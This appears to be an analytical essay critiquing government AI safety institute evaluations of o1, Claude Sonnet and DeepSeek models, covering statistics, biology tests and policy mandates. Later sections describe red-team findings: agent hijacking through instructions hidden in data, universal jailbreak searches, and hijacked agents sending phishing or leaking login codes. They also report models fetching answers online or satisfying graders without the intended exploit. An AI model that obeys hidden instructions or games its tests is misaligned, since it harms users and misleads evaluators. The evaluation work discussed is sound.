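In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI write that o1 "strictly outperformed all reference models", which they immediately define to mean that it solved every challenge that any of the other four models solved, plus three that none of them did. The post describes o1 as "on par" with those models and presents the same result as an exception. The bullet point below that sentence gives the scores and the three extra challenges, so the institutes hid nothing. But the two phrases will lead officials to expect different things of the model.

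The printed standard errors are 8.0 points for o1 and 7.6 for each of the two runners-up. If the errors were independent, the error of the ten-point difference would be

√(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11.0,

and the lead would be less than one standard error. That calculation is too pessimistic, because all the models faced the same challenges. o1 solved everything the upgraded Sonnet solved and four more, so the two models differ on only four tasks, all in o1's favour. Calculated from the task-by-task differences, the standard error is about 4.8 points and the lead about 2.1 standard errors, right at the usual threshold.

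With only four tasks, a cruder check is safer. If the two models were equally good, each task on which they differed would be a coin toss, and one model or the other would win all four one time in eight. Such a result is suggestive, but most scientists would want stronger evidence before calling one model better than another.

The word "strictly" also depends on a single successful attempt. o1 solved one web challenge, called motp, in one of ten attempts, while the upgraded Sonnet solved it in six. If o1's true success rate on that challenge is 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and the sentence in the technical report would then be false. Of the three extra cryptography challenges, o1 solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. The first is a solid difference, since the four reference models failed all 40 of their combined attempts.

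"Strictly outperformed" correctly describes the results on these 40 challenges, but it is a poor guide to how the models would compare on another 40. The data cannot rule out equal performance, but they fit a lead of 20 percentage points about as well, so they don't show that the models are "on par". The institutes could have written that o1 solved four more challenges than the next best model, and that its lead on a similar set might be anywhere from zero to about eight.

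The technical report contains some evidence for each wording. As in November, no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. By that rough measure, o1 solved additional challenges within the existing limit of difficulty but did not raise that limit. However, o1 kept solving more challenges late in its attempts, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress. US AISI ended every attempt at 100 messages, so a higher message limit might have widened o1's lead.

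The reference models' scores give a sense of the noise. Between November and December, the older Sonnet went from solving 14 of these challenges to 13, while the upgraded Sonnet went from 13 to 14.

### "On par" in software

The post's overall sentence covers all three subjects, with cryptography as the only exception. The table below lists the post's five numerical comparisons. As with the November results, the errors are calculated from the task scores, with each British task family counted as one task.

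| Test | o1 | Best reference model | Gap in points | Approximate standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 45% | 35% | 10 | 5 |
| 13 apprentice cyber tasks (UK) | 36% (46% in one place) | 46% | −10 or 0 | at least 8 |
| 8 machine-learning tasks (US) | 48% | 49% | −1 | 6 |
| 7 families of software tasks (UK) | 50% | 67% | −17 | 6 |
| 8 families of reasoning tasks (UK) | 57% | 58% | −1 | 7 |

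"On par" describes the machine-learning and reasoning results well, but not the British software tests. On those tests, o1 scored 17 points below the upgraded Sonnet, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, and did worse on six of the seven families. This is stronger statistical evidence of a difference than the cryptography result, which favored o1, but the institutes did not list it as an exception.

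The institutes may have seen the report mainly as a search for new dangers, in which case a weaker score needs no special mention. There is also good reason to doubt that the deficit fully reflects weaker ability. The largest drop came in Bugged Tools, a family of tasks in which the model answers questions with outside tools that may be faulty. o1 scored 24% on it, compared with 72% for the upgraded Sonnet and 73% for o1-preview. It would be odd for a new model to lose two thirds of its predecessor's score on one kind of task through a real loss of ability, so the faults in the tested version's own tool use are a more likely cause. Without that family, the gap shrinks to about 12 points. UK AISI had also fixed the worst faults in its software agent after practice runs on the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-4o, and it did little tuning beyond that.

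The machine-learning test changed between the November and December reports. The institutes say that US AISI used nine tasks, as it had in November, but they list results for only eight, and the averages match those eight. They don't comment on the missing task, which was about predicting house prices. US AISI also changed the limits from five attempts of up to 60 messages to ten attempts of up to 100 messages or two hours of tool use. The upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 57% in the first report to 49% in the second, which readers could mistake for a decline in the model itself.

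If only the best of each model's ten attempts counts, o1 scores highest of the five models, with 81% against 78% for o1-preview. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so this doesn't contradict "on par". It does suggest that the tested version was more erratic than weak, with bad attempts lowering its overall score.

### The apprentice score

US AISI and UK AISI published two different scores for o1 on UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. The list of findings that opens the cyber part of the technical report gives 46% for both o1 and the best reference model. A few pages later, UK AISI's results give 36% for o1 and 46% for the upgraded Sonnet. The web post also gives 36% and 46%.

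The 36% score on apprentice tasks is doubtful. The scores are Pass@10 rates, and the results section gives the number of apprentice tasks as 13. Five tasks out of 13 would be 38% and six would be 46%, so no whole number of tasks gives 36%. There were 14 apprentice tasks in November, and five out of 14 is 36%, so someone may have divided by the old total. Or someone may have copied o1's overall scores from its scores for finding vulnerabilities alone, which appear just below and are identical (79% on non-expert tasks and 36% on apprentice tasks). The 36% may also be left over from the first report, where it was the upgraded Sonnet's score.

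The published text does not show which of these happened. o1 probably completed five or six tasks, and the upgraded Sonnet's 46% means six, so the models were either level or one task apart. The discrepancy hardly matters for judging o1's abilities, but it matters more for trust in the summary, because the test as described could not have produced the number that most people saw.

Sonnet's score also rose between the two reports. In November, US AISI and UK AISI reported that it solved 36% of 14 apprentice tasks, or five. The December report gives 46% of 13, or six. The missing task may have been about operating systems, since apprentice tasks in that category fell from four to three. The December report doesn't explain why the score or the number of tasks changed. It also gives three models a score of 60% on the three operating-system tasks, where the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67%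 and 100%.

Neither institute seems to have corrected any of this. The web post is marked as updated on 4 February 2025, but it has no note of what changed and still has 36% against 46%.

Several of the errors come from text that the institutes carried over from the first report. In the software section of the post, they call o1 "the upgraded model", a phrase they had used for Sonnet. The technical report says there are three reference models but lists four. It also repeats the impossible count of overlapping tasks from the November report. Separately, the American cyber table gives o1's average success rate as 34.5%, but its rates on the individual challenges average 35.5%.

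Reusing a text is sensible because it saves time when access to a model is short and makes two reports easier to compare. But readers can trust the comparison only if someone has checked which numbers and descriptions still apply, and nobody seems to have done so thoroughly here. The errors I have described don't consistently favour OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests haste.

### Biology

US AISI again used five sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, and UK AISI again withheld its biology findings. Without tools, o1 scored below PhD-level experts on everything except reading tables. With biology software, its score on questions about DNA and protein sequences rose significantly and approached the experts' score. The upgraded Sonnet had scored slightly above the experts in November. The software made only a marginal difference to o1's score on molecular cloning.

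US AISI then tried two variations that it had not reported for Sonnet. In the first, it asked o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and scored only the most frequent answer. This voting helps when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, a single answer is usually wrong, but the most common of 20 answers is usually right. With voting, o1 matched the human experts on cloning.

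This technique is more practical than taking the best of ten attempts, because the user doesn't need to know which answer is correct. But it costs 20 times as much as a single attempt, which was too much for the 600 sequence questions. US AISI did not try it there, so the report doesn't show whether o1 would have overtaken the experts on them. The 33 cloning questions are too few to show more than rough equality between o1 and the experts.

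The other variation made the test harder. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by eliminating bad options, so US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions, 40 from each of five types, to make the model supply the answer. Scores for o1 and most of the reference models fell. The exception was the type about how many pieces an enzyme will cut a strand of DNA into, where o1 did about as well as before.

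Part of the fall came from strict marking. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for the length of a DNA fragment when the answer key had 379. A laboratory worker who needed only a rough fragment size would probably not notice the difference, though in other tasks a single misplaced letter of DNA can ruin an experiment. The multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate what o1 knows, and the scores on the rewritten questions probably understate how useful it would be.

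The post included little of this. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that o1's performance was "generally comparable to best-performing reference models" and that tools improved it, particularly on sequences. They left out the voting, the rewritten questions, and the comparison with human experts. That comparison had been the most informative part of the November summary. Without it, readers of the December post cannot tell whether o1 and the reference models perform at the level of a student or a professional.

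The frankest sentence about biology is in the technical report's list of future work, where US AISI "remain uncertain" how o1's abilities may translate into real-world risks, because better tests are lacking and no laboratory study has measured whether the model helps people carry out the relevant work. This caveat is more useful than the post's general remark that the findings are preliminary, because it identifies which evidence is missing. It would have fitted easily under the post's biology heading.

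OpenAI had been more specific in its system card, published 13 days earlier, where it rated o1 a medium risk for chemical and biological threats. It found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because they would still lack the laboratory skills. OpenAI had tested the model directly on questions about threats, whereas US AISI had tested it on ordinary research skills, so the two findings are compatible. Still, the only plain statement of o1's biological risk available in December 2024 came from OpenAI, which was selling the model.

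## Reception of the 2024 reports and the new mandates of 2025

Neither developer made much public use of the government tests. OpenAI's o1 system card, published 13 days before the institutes' report, has one sentence on the joint exercise, which says that US AISI and UK AISI had tested "a version of the o1 model" and that the results were "not included in this report". The same card describes METR's tests, so OpenAI had no general objection to publishing an outsider's results. In October, Anthropic had likewise mentioned the joint testing of the upgraded Sonnet without giving any findings. Both companies wrote before the institutes had published anything, and they may have wanted to let the governments publish first.

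The omission mattered more for o1, because the institutes published no safeguard tests of it. To know how well o1 refused harmful requests, readers had to rely on OpenAI's own figures, which may well be right. OpenAI called the o1 family "our most robust models to date" and found that, on its harder set of harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 93% for o1-preview.

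### Advocates, press and officials

The Center for AI Policy used the Sonnet report most forcefully. US AISI and UK AISI had written in their post that jailbreaks usually worked, that this matched earlier research on other AI systems, and that the result could not by itself determine the model's risks. The center repeated the first two points almost word for word, left out the third, and concluded that the biology and safeguard results "raise alarming questions about the state of AI safety".

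The group's alarm came from combining two findings that the institutes had reported separately. It called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination", which is right in principle, but US AISI had tested ordinary laboratory skills. It had not measured whether Sonnet would help anyone alter a pathogen, and the group inferred that it "could". The group also wrote that in any other industry a product "failing key safety tests" would face a recall, but the institutes had set no pass mark and had told readers not to draw conclusions about release.

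The group did read one caveat well. It took the institutes' warning about their limited time and resources to mean that real users would probably find more ways past the safeguards. Although the group was very worried, its minimum request was modest. It asked Congress to formally authorise US AISI and let it continue its research and its work on standards.

Press coverage of the same report varied. On the day of publication, MLex sent its subscribers a summary that covered only the procedure and contained no scores. TIME reported Sonnet's lead in software, which was within the margin of error.

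Ministers and legislators seem to have used the two reports very little. On 24 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about the institute's future. Kyle (2025) claimed there had been "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. The institute had co-written two reports on such capabilities in the previous four months, but the only report he cited was the *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

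The joint reports would have been weak evidence for a trend anyway, because the November report showed no statistically clear gain over existing models, and in December US AISI and UK AISI described o1 as largely "on par" with existing models.

The American record looks similar. When the Commerce Department announced the institute's new role in June 2025, it mentioned neither report. A year later Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to defend the centre's published research and cited two evaluations, both of DeepSeek models. These few documents do not rule out that someone quoted the 2024 reports in a hearing or a debate, but one would expect them to cite the reports. The reports gave politicians little to quote, because the institutes had refused to call either model safe or dangerous and had warned against using their comparisons as a ranking.

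### The British renaming

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

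The joint reports had not covered either of those two topics, so dropping them removed nothing from what the institute had been publishing about particular models. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But the work on crime was new, and the release does not mention software and AI development, which the institutes had tested in both 2024 reports. Those tests matter mostly to people who worry that AI systems will speed up their own improvement or escape human control.

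Ten days later, Kyle partly restored that concern in a letter, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government must not ignore this. The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that he also made a written statement to the Commons that day, which a minister repeated in the Lords.

In the letter, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction that does not appear in the press release. The instruction names no country and covers both Chinese open-weight models and unreleased American ones. It also treats a model's origin as irrelevant to the risk, almost the opposite of the American government's approach that summer.

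In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the release to keep working with the institute. The government was therefore presenting Anthropic as a partner in its growth plans while one of its institutes tested the company's models. There is no sign that this affected any test, but the institute relies on developers' goodwill for early access, and a growth agreement gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with them.

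### The American renaming

The US institute changed its name less than four months later, and its tasks changed much more. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of US AISI, which had tested models by voluntary agreement and could not stop a release.

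Lutnick then said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI. This statement matters more for the reports because the two jobs can conflict. Publishing a poor result for an American model would be good evaluation but might not enhance the industry's position. The department also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government and asked it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

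Some tasks on the department's list continue the old work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" is probably meant to exclude more speculative dangers. That standard is awkward for biology, though, because US AISI had just written that it remained uncertain how test scores translated into real risks.

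CAISI would also take on new tasks, assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". It would look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider control a system or change its behaviour. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

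| Subject | Joint reports of 2024 | UK statements, February 2025 | Commerce statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tested | Named | Named |
| Biological risks | Tested (US results only) | Named | Named |
| Chemical weapons | Not covered | Named | Named |
| Software and AI development | Tested | Not named | Not named |
| Model safeguards | Tested for Sonnet only | Not named | Not named, apart from general "vulnerabilities" |
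| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not covered | Named | Not named |
| Foreign influence and backdoors | Not covered | Not named | Named, for adversaries' systems |
| Foreign adoption and competition | Not covered | Not named | Named |

The last row requires a kind of comparison that the institutes had warned against in their 2024 disclaimer. To assess the state of international competition, CAISI has to say whose models are better and by how much. Better methods, such as using more tasks and putting equal effort into tuning each model's agent, could make that possible, but the new mandate did not itself make the scores more precise. Measuring adoption also requires figures on downloads or sales, which model tests do not provide.

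Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Chris MacKenzie. The testing agreements and the work on cyber and biological risks remained on the task list, which supports the group's reading. Carvao's reading is a better fit for the new tasks and for what CAISI then published.

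### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, make public its findings on how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's "talking points and censorship". Frontier models are among the most capable of their time.

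The American government now added freedom of speech to CAISI's remit, for Chinese models, after the British government had removed it from its own institute's remit in February. The instruction comes in a passage on free speech and American values, in which the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. To address political bias in American models, the White House said that federal agencies should buy only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but it did not ask CAISI in this passage to check whether they are.

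The White House plan also gave CAISI a part in gathering and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, alongside the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Security Council. Intelligence analysts combine incomplete evidence into a judgement and often keep their sources secret, whereas NIST's measurement scientists normally publish their methods so that others can repeat them.

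The plan also repeated the June instruction about adversaries' systems nearly word for word and added where to look, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes as "in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy".

The plan also covered American models. The White House wanted CAISI to work with frontier developers to evaluate national-security risks, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and wanted agencies to recruit leading researchers for this work. The Institute for Law & AI praised the plan's attention to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and argued that guarding against them should be a bipartisan priority. The White House also gave CAISI a role in a research programme on how models work internally (interpretability) and how people can control them. But its clearest instruction to publish test results concerned Chinese models. CAISI's first report under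 the new mandate, on DeepSeek, came out in September.

### American models after o1

CAISI continued to test American models. US AISI had set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, and it was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. The Miami Herald wrote in its account of the announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

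Only a handful of those evaluations have become public reports. CAISI appears to have published no full report on an American model since the December 2024 report on o1, but it still uses American models as the standard of comparison in its reports. Budd praised CAISI for publicly showing how the leading Chinese models compared with "U.S. offerings".

Results for American models reached the public mostly through the developers. The fullest example is OpenAI's post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025). In July, CAISI's testers had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They at first thought that OpenAI's other defences made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in data that the agent reads. The combined attack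 worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI's part began in May 2025 and covered biological misuse. OpenAI gave its testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some safeguards removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off its system for banning accounts. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI strengthened its defences and let them try again.

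In some ways this post is more useful than the two government posts of 2024. It explains how an attack worked, how often it succeeded and what the company did about it, whereas the institutes reported nothing about Anthropic's response to their Sonnet findings. OpenAI argues that continuing work of this kind "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations", which is probably true for fixing a product. There is also a good reason to tell the company about a weakness before publishing the details, because attackers can use them until the company fixes it.

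The public still learns much less from the post than from a government report. OpenAI chose the examples. It says that CAISI had tested its models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities for over a year, but it gives no scores. It also does not say how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on, so readers cannot calculate an error bar.

OpenAI also paraphrases UK AISI's opinion, beginning with its view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. According to OpenAI, finding a universal attack towards the end of testing took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get a real attacker banned. This implies that a skilled tester could still find one. The institutes had been blunter about Sonnet in November 2024, when they wrote that jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most cases.

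In a similar published account, Anthropic says both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The two governments had published a joint report on Anthropic's Sonnet the year before, but the public account of these later tests came from the company.

In June 2026 White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. On 26 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

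CAISI seems to have published at least one report during the pause. Its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 must have appeared after Z.ai released the model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. By November, though, ABC News was carrying an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might get findings altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

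The procedures are also hard to examine. The government settled a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project in September, but then declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

This selection can easily mislead readers of the public record. Suppose CAISI finds the same weakness in an American model and a Chinese one. It tells the American developer privately, and the developer fixes it and perhaps writes a post about the fix. The Chinese model's weakness appears in a government report with a success rate. Each decision is defensible on its own, since the American company can update its product, while nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers that already run it. But a reader who compared the two texts would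 conclude that the Chinese model was much less secure, even though CAISI had found no difference.

The absence of a report on an American model is therefore not evidence that it did well. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. American buyers can look up an American car's results, but for an American AI model they mostly depend on its maker's account of the government's tests.

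Another federal body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since published safeguard results for American products. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. Because the GAO answers to Congress, the White House could not have ordered it to pause publication as it had ordered CAISI to do.

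## The September 2025 CAISI report on DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the White House asked it, in the AI Action Plan, to study Chinese systems. Unlike Sonnet and o1, which were evaluated before deployment, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 were already public. CAISI could therefore download them without asking permission, and it mentions no contact with DeepSeek in its press release. The findings came too late to change how DeepSeek released the models, but they could still affect whether companies built products on the models or government departments allowed them on their computers.

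CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Only gpt-oss has open weights, which makes it the closest American equivalent, but CAISI doesn't name it in the release's findings. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and censorship. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

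CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's own service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore describe the models without any filters that DeepSeek adds on its website. The weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are not public, so CAISI must have tested those models through a hosted service, where any filters run by the companies would have helped those models' results.

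### From "may pose a risk" to "dangerous"

The full report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, has the most cautious wording. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* quotes its main warning, that the "expanding use of these models may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. A risk is a possibility of harm, so the sentence means only that harm may be possible. Hardly any test result could have contradicted it, and an official can't tell from it whether the danger is remote or likely. Words that estimate likelihood, such as "probably" or "unlikely", would have been more useful.

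In the press release, CAISI kept "may pose a risk" but worded the comparisons more firmly. It found that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models in performance, cost, security and adoption" and twice called them "far more susceptible" to attack.

The release also quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who left out the "may". He said that "American AI dominates", that DeepSeek is "trailing far behind", and that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results could not show that models from other companies, whether French, Canadian or Chinese, were dangerous.

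According to Daily Security Review, the researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the subjects they had tested, and wanted later work to cover more subjects and more ways of using the models. The release has neither caveat, and its closest equivalent is a remark that the attacks on agents took place in a simulated environment.

### "Over 20% more tasks"

CAISI wrote that the performance gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model "solves over 20% more tasks" than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. This could mean a gap of 20 percentage points, or a fifth more tasks than V3.1 solved. The scores show that CAISI meant the second, and that the figure is a minimum.

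CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking again included scores on eight of the benchmarks. The table below lists these scores with the gap calculated both ways.

| Benchmark | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gap in points | Extra tasks solved by best US model | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 | 33.5 | 84% | 49.5 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 82% | 42.2 |
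| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 54.8 | 11.9 | 22% | 42.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 77.6 | 14.3 | 18% | 72.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 86.2 | 5.6 | 6% | 82.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 79.3 | 7.6 | 10% | 71.2 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 82.2 | 5.5 | 7% | 77.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 89.0 | 1.2 | 1% | 85.5 |

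"Over 20%" is accurate for software engineering but much too low for cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 80% more. CAISI understated what is probably its strongest result. The 20% to 80% range that Daily Security Review took from the full report would have been more informative.

Cybench has 40 tasks and is very probably the set of public challenges that US AISI gave to Sonnet and o1 in 2024. By the method used for those reports, the standard errors are at most 7.1 points for GPT-5 and 7.8 for V3.1, and the error of the difference is at most about

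√(7.1² + 7.8²) ≈ 10.5.

The 33.5-point gap is more than three times that. None of the five gaps in the Sonnet post reached two standard errors, so CAISI had much better grounds for saying one model was ahead. The 30-point gap on CVE-Bench is less certain because CAISI's version seems to have only 15 tasks, so the gap's standard error could be as large as 18 points.

The phrase "lag behind U.S. models" is too broad, however. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three (GPQA and both mathematics tests), and Opus 4's lead on Cybench was only 6.9 points, well within the margin of error. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, an open-weight U.S. model, on six of the eight, including by 12 points on fixing bugs, and lost only on the two cyber tests. CAISI does specify "the best U.S. reference models" in the detailed finding, but the release's opening lines omit that qualification, as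 does Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates."

### Objections to the scores

In *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025), Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who write about open models, made the most specific technical criticism. They found that CAISI's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and another question set were close to DeepSeek's own figures, but that the SWE-bench Verified score was "off by a wide margin", which they blamed on a weak harness (or scaffold). They concluded that the report "undersells" DeepSeek on one of the benchmarks that matter most to developers.

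CAISI had anticipated part of this. According to Daily Security Review, the full report attributes the discrepancy to chance and to differences in agents, token budgets, tools and datasets, and advises caution about developers' own scores. The warning is fair, because companies have good reason to publish their best runs. But this warning does not show that CAISI's agent was good enough. Government testers can also fail at elicitation, as the trouble with o1's tools had shown.

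The criticism applies less to the 11.9-point gap than to the score. If CAISI ran every model in the same harness, a weak harness would have held back GPT-5 and Opus 4 as well. It might have hurt V3.1 more, though, and a standard error doesn't measure that. If CAISI used the same 498 tasks as in other runs, the standard error of the gap would be only about three points. That makes the result look more certain than it is, because a better harness could plausibly move a score by more than that.

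The evaluation also had a fault that favoured GPT-5. In November 2025 CAISI described how it had searched its old test logs for cheating with a language model and checked the results by hand. Cybench uses puzzles from past competitions, and many of the solutions are online. CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 fetching a solution from the internet. It found none for R1, R1-0528 or Opus 4, and it did not list V3.1.

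CAISI does not say whether these were the runs behind the DeepSeek report. If they were, and if GPT-5 would have failed all three tasks in every attempt without the internet, its score would fall by 7.5 points to 66.0, still 26 points ahead of V3.1. On CVE-Bench, CAISI found that Opus 4 had sometimes satisfied the automatic grader without exploiting the intended flaw. Excluding Opus 4 would make little difference, since GPT-5 scored 65.6% on that test and is not on the list of models that did this. The search may have missed some cases, but the known cases do not undermine the finding that GPT-5 was much better than V3.1 at cyber tasks.

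Hartford, a far more hostile critic, objected to CAISI's use of private tests. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and complains that nobody outside could reproduce the "secret benchmarks". Hartford discloses making "uncensored" models, and so has a stake in how governments treat open weights. The objection is reasonable in general, although private tasks protect against memorised answers. In this case, the ranking does not depend on the private tests, since the largest gap is on Cybench, which anyone can download.

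Hartford also wrote that CAISI had left out other open models, naming Llama, Mistral and Falcon. CAISI did omit those three, but it tested gpt-oss, which is also an open model. The comparison with gpt-oss supports the essay's argument about performance more than Hartford recognised.

### "35% less"

CAISI headed its cost finding with the claim that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Both plurals are misleading, because the figure beneath compares one DeepSeek model with one U.S. model. CAISI found that "one U.S. reference model" cost 35% less on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI did not name the U.S. model in the finding, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.

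According to Daily Security Review, CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because its performance was similar to V3.1's, and acknowledged limits to the comparison in the full report. The choice is sensible, because comparing V3.1 with GPT-5 would have mixed up price and quality. But it means that in the release, one American model wins on performance and a different one wins on cost. A reader who sees "lag behind U.S. models in performance, cost" could easily think that a single model was both better and cheaper, which CAISI did not claim.

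Hartford misstated the finding as DeepSeek costing more "per token", and gave no methodology. Developers charge by the token, a word fragment that a model reads or writes, but CAISI measured the cost of completing tasks. Ticong reports that CAISI counted retries and tool use. A model with a lower list price can cost more for the same work. If it costs half as much per token but needs three times as many tokens, the total is one and a half times as much.

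A saving of 35% means V3.1 cost about 54% more than GPT-5-mini. The saving is an average over 13 benchmarks, and the release does not show how much it varied between them. It also has limited relevance to a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, because the company pays for hardware and electricity rather than by the token.

Ticong also mentions that V3.1 responds more slowly, taking 1.7 seconds on average against 1.2 for the leading American models. Response time depends heavily on the hardware and the number of users, so this figure reflects a particular installation more than the model.

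### Hijacked agents

CAISI reported that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's "most secure model", were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to derail them. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The "frontier models" in this comparison were GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI also tested gpt-oss, which the full report said "matched or exceeded the robustness of all DeepSeek models". "Matched" suggests that the difference between open-weight models was much smaller than twelvefold, at least in some cases. CAISI left the gpt-oss result out of the release, so its readers could not tell how much of the gap came from DeepSeek's work and how much from a weakness that open-weight models share.

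The release does not give the rates behind the multiple of 12. Ticong gives one pair of rates from the full report. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, and the American models did so in 4%. Daily Security Review gives another pair, in which V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none. Neither pair is for R1-0528, so they cannot confirm the multiple of 12, but they show why a multiple is a poor summary. The login-code rates give a multiple of about nine, but it would be 12 if the American rate were 3% and seven if it were 5%. The phishing test has no multiple because the American rate was zero.

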